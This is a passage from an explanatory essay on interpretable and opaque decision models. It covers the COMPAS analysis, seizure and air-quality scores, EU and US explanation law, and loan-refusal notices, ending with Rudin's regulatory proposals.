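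In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reporters Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the secret COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County with what happened to them over two years. COMPAS wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Using a statistical model that included race, criminal history, later offences, age and gender, ProPublica concluded that neither criminal history nor the type of crime explained the disparity. In that model, Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher risk score for any future crime, and 77% more likely to get one for violent crime.

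Northpointe disputed the analysis and defended the accuracy of its scores. Rudin objects that a stand-in model can use race even if COMPAS does not. COMPAS seems to depend nonlinearly on age, and a stand-in model that gets the age curve wrong can attribute part of age's effect to race.

In an extreme, invented example, a secret score depends only on age. It is 8 at age 20, 6 at 25, and 4 from 30 onwards. One group of defendants has two people, aged 20 and 25, and another has two, aged 30 and 60. If an analyst fits a straight line for age plus a term for the group, the fitted model gives the first group about 2.8 extra points, although the score does not use group membership. A straight line cannot fall steeply among young people and then stay flat, so the group term accounts for most of the difference between the groups' average scores.

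This objection weakens the 45% and 77% figures but does not affect ProPublica's comparison of wrong predictions, which needed no stand-in model. A score can have unequal error rates without using race. Publishing the formula would show whether race is an input, but people would still need data on later arrests to check whether the errors fall more heavily on one group. They would need the same data to check the three-rule list, even though anyone can read its rules.

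### An air-quality model during a wildfire

Rudin describes another secret model used to give people safety advice. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a BreezoMeter model that rated the air as "good" and ideal for outdoor activities. Other models rated it as dangerously bad, and people reported ash covering their cars.

The ash and the comparison with other models exposed the error, but outsiders could not find its cause. With a readable model, they might have been able to tell whether the measurements or the formula were wrong, or whether the model was being used outside the conditions it was built for. An explanation layer might also have helped, but only if the company had made it available. Rudin argues that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free air-quality index would have given a reliable result. The episode supports checking safety models of any design against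 independent measurements.

### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

2HELPS2B is an interpretable score for hospital patients at risk of seizures. Many seizures in intensive care cause no visible convulsions, so doctors look for them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Long recordings are expensive and need trained staff. According to *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, monitoring some patients for a long time can leave others without access when equipment is scarce.

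One score for predicting seizure risk has six items, covering the patient's history of seizures and five patterns in the EEG. A higher total means a higher risk, and doctors can use it to help decide how long to keep monitoring. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* reports that researchers have validated the score in patients with critical illness or a recent brain injury. The total will be wrong if someone misreads the EEG, but a specialist who doubts it can go back to the recording and check each item.

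Predicting seizures well may not improve patients' outcomes. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to 30 to 48 hours of monitoring or two 20-minute recordings. Longer monitoring found more seizures and related patterns, but about the same number of patients in each group had died after six months. The trial did not test the score, which could still be valuable if it directs scarce equipment to the patients who need it most.

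A more recent retrospective study, *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, examined how the score relates to recovery and deaths in hospital among critically ill patients. A link could help doctors predict patients' outcomes, but it would not show that using the score changes those outcomes. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare patients whose doctors use the score to plan monitoring with similar patients whose doctors do not.

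## What laws and safety rules require of an explanation

None of the rules in the table below requires builders to use an interpretable model. The rules differ in who should receive an explanation and whether it must be faithful.

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | Status in December 2026 | Must it be faithful? | Could an explanation layer satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection, Article 15 | A person subject to a fully automated decision | In force | Yes, in substance | Yes, if it describes the real procedure |
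| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The organisation and staff using the system | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not stated | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | Little or no effect before December 2027 | Not stated | Probably |
| US exemption for clinical software | The clinician | In force, but optional | Implied | Unclear |
| European aviation guidance of 2024 | Pilots, controllers, engineers and investigators | Not binding | It should be reliable | Yes |

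Only the first row rests on a court ruling. The other answers in the last two columns are interpretations of the wording.

### Data protection and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows them, for example with the person's explicit consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2018, Rudin objected that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

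The Court of Justice of the European Union set out much of what EU law requires of an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court handling her case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

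An expert advised the Austrian court that the woman needed her own data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held instead that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

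The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. This ruling is hard to reconcile with an older criticism, repeated by Leonelli, that legal rights to explanation are weak because they do not require faithfulness. But the Court did not say how to test faithfulness or how much error is acceptable, so companies still have to work that out.

An explanation layer could meet the Court's standard. The company can rerun the model that made the decision with changed data to give her the kind of counterfactual explanation the judges described. A SHAP chart is riskier, because people may mistake its numbers for the effects of changing the data. A company with a short scoring system has an easier task, because it can show the points themselves.

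A company cannot refuse to explain a decision merely by calling its model a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. This also lets an independent body compare the explanation with the model, which the customer could not do herself. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a secret.

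The right is less useful to a hospital patient whose doctor makes a real decision, because that decision is not fully automated. But Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in the earlier SCHUFA case, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might cover a hospital whose staff follow a score almost automatically, but SCHUFA was about contracts, not medical care.

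### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals.

The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* requires that the staff who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to override it and stay aware that people tend to rely on the system too much.

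Neither article mentions faithfulness, and the reference to tools suggests that legislators expected some developers to add explanation layers. But an explanation that misleads staff about the output would hardly help them interpret it correctly. Adding an explanation also does not show that staff can resist bad advice, since clinicians in experiments often followed wrong recommendations even when they saw explanations. Developers who want good evidence of effective oversight would have to test the system with the people who will use it.

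These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

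Many systems will have longer than that. The duties apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and its developer can keep selling new copies of the old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private hospital could still buy an old opaque model in 2031 that never had to meet Articles 13 and 14. It is unclear whether retraining such a model on new patients would count as a significant change.

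Article 86 of the AI Act lets affected people demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This right covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output, so it reaches further than the GDPR right. But it applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, so it does not cover a ward alert that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

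An organisation might satisfy Article 86 without explaining the model. A hospital could tell a patient that a triage system had recommended a lower priority, that a nurse had agreed, and which symptoms the nurse had considered. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If judges agree, they may ask for the procedure "actually applied" under Article 86 too.

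Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, as scheduled, but the right it grants seems to have no practical effect before December 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk under Annex III do not apply until then.

### The US exemption for software that clinicians can check

American law gives developers an incentive to explain rather than a duty. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised twice in January 2026, most recently on 29 January.

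Software has to meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not process medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

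Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the full wording of the last three criteria, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives that of the first. Under the first criterion, a system that reads chest X-rays cannot qualify, even if its model is fully interpretable.

The fourth criterion depends on what doctors need to review. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* reports that the software should show relevant patient facts and other knowns and unknowns so that professionals can apply their own judgement. A doctor could use such a display to decide that a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure needs intensive care, even if the model's recommendation was based on something else. The doctor would then have judged the patient independently without reviewing the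 basis of the recommendation. The statute refers to the basis, which favours requiring a faithful explanation, but the criterion includes no test of faithfulness.

Doctors also need enough time to review the recommendation independently. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible. An alert that gives staff minutes to respond may therefore fail the fourth criterion even if its explanation is good.

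Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require a review before it goes on sale. A developer with an opaque model can accept that scrutiny instead of making every recommendation reviewable by clinicians. Under the exemption, a clinician's ability to check the advice partly substitutes for checks by the regulator.

### Aviation

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act affect the makers of aircraft and air traffic control systems only indirectly. The European Parliament and Council require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. This provision has applied since July 2026 and leaves the existing aviation authorities and approval procedures in place.

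The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out explainability objectives for machine learning in a 2024 concept paper, which is guidance, not law. The paper describes explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It separates the needs of engineers and accident investigators from those of the pilots and controllers who use the system.

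The word "reliable" suggests that explanations should be faithful, and the guidance leaves builders free to add an explanation layer. Explanations for pilots and controllers are meant to help them judge whether the advice is appropriate. Hawk's display did this by letting controllers see that the agent was too cautious. Timing matters more in the cockpit, where a pilot who must obey a collision warning immediately has no time to study reasons. A detailed explanation is therefore more useful in training or after the flight.

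### The reasons for a refused loan

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Caraker and colleagues use this law to show why unstable attributions matter legally. In their example, a lender's model uses annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. If the lender retrains the model with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income as the main factor about half the time and debt-to-income ratio the other half. They conclude that whether a notice cites income as the main reason is a matter of chance.

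An invented example shows what this could mean for an applicant. Two training runs on the same data produce these models, and the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more:

- Model F: score = 70 − 5 for low income − 15 for a high debt ratio
- Model G: score = 70 − 15 for low income − 5 for a high debt ratio

| Applicant | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 70, approve | 70, approve |
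| Low income only | 65, approve | 55, refuse |
| High debt ratio only | 55, refuse | 65, approve |
| Both (our applicant) | 50, refuse | 50, refuse |

The lender uses model F, denies our applicant, and tells her that the main reason was debt. She spends a year paying it off and applies again. Her score under model F would now be 65, enough for approval, but the lender has since retrained and uses model G, which gives her 55. The lender denies her again, and its second notice lists low income as the main reason.

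Both notices were faithful because each correctly described the model that had made the decision. Instability makes a notice a poor guide to what the applicant should do next, but it does not make the notice false. It also means that the lender must keep a copy of the model that decided each case, because nobody can later check the first notice without model F.

Averaging the models would misdescribe the decision, as with the two blood measures. The average of F and G takes off 10 points for each problem. But under model F, clearing the debt was enough to get the loan, and having a normal income with the same high ratio was not.

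A notice that lists both reasons without ranking them would stay the same after retraining, but the applicant would not learn which change would be enough for approval. A lender could add a counterfactual from the model it used, as the European judges suggested, and warn that a later model may differ. Choosing an interpretable model would not solve the problem, since F and G are both readable.

Caraker and colleagues also argue that developers will have to disclose unstable attributions under Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires them to report "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This is their interpretation rather than a regulator's, but it is reasonable for credit decisions, because an applicant who receives an arbitrary reason may be unable to contest a refusal.

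### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin wants the law to address the choice of model as well as the explanation. Her stronger proposal would bar anyone from deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. Sellers would have to make sure that no equally good interpretable model exists, and selling an opaque model when one does could count as false advertising.

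Trade secrets are an obstacle, because a company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could copy the formula onto a sheet of paper. Rudin accepts this, but objects that the companies profiting from secret models are not necessarily harmed by the models' errors. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing mistake in a complicated score, without any loss to the company that made it. She also doubts that secrecy is needed to stop people gaming a score, because if the score measures the right things, people can raise it only by improving.

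Companies might also invest less. Rudin concedes that BreezoMeter might never have developed its air-quality model if the law had required the model to be transparent, and that too broad a mandate could discourage useful work. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public, which might attract academics and charities. A single payment might not cover the years of testing and updating that a hospital model needs.

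The hardest problem is deciding what counts as equal performance. In Krishnamoorthy's benchmark, the explainable boosting machine almost matched LightGBM on AUC but fell further behind on F1. A regulator would have to choose which measure to use, which patients to test on, and how large a difference to ignore. It would also have to decide whether a model with thousands of parts counts as interpretable. A seller that reports finding no equally accurate interpretable model may simply not have searched thoroughly.

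The mandate would also apply less often than Rudin expected in 2018. The best opaque models for tabular data now often outperform interpretable ones by a few percentage points, and her rule would allow opaque models in those cases.

Rudin's weaker proposal avoids some of these difficulties. Organisations could still introduce opaque models, but they would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then decide whether the extra accuracy justified the loss of interpretability. Rudin adds that developers would have to try interpretable methods, and would risk criticism if they didn't try them properly.

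That last point is optimistic, because a seller benefits if the readable model does badly, and outsiders without the data cannot easily show that it was built carelessly. An independent tester could reduce the problem by running both kinds of model on data the seller has never seen. With that addition, the weaker proposal seems better, because a hospital would learn the size of the accuracy gap and a regulator would not have to declare two models equal.

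### Requiring validation and monitoring instead

Others argue that regulators should focus less on how a model works and more on how well it performs. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to make models safe. A rule based on this view could require a hospital to test a model on its own patients before use, count only predictions made before staff had acted, and retest the model after every update.

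Such a rule could catch faults like that of the first Epic sepsis model, which researchers found using patients' records, without seeing inside the model. It could miss faults like the asthma pattern, because the pneumonia models would have passed an accuracy test on past patients. People found that fault by reading a rule that one of the models had learned. A trial in which doctors acted on the model's advice might also have revealed it, but would have put patients at risk.

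The EU's AI Act leaves open whether developers use interpretable models or after-the-fact explanations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, accuracy, robustness and transparency among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Developers must also have a plan for monitoring these systems after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027.

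Monitoring can protect patients even if nobody has told them about the model, but it is much less help to someone who wants to contest a decision. If our loan applicant learns that the lender's model is right about 90% of borrowers, she still does not know whether the lender had the wrong figure for her debt, or whether correcting it would have got her the loan.
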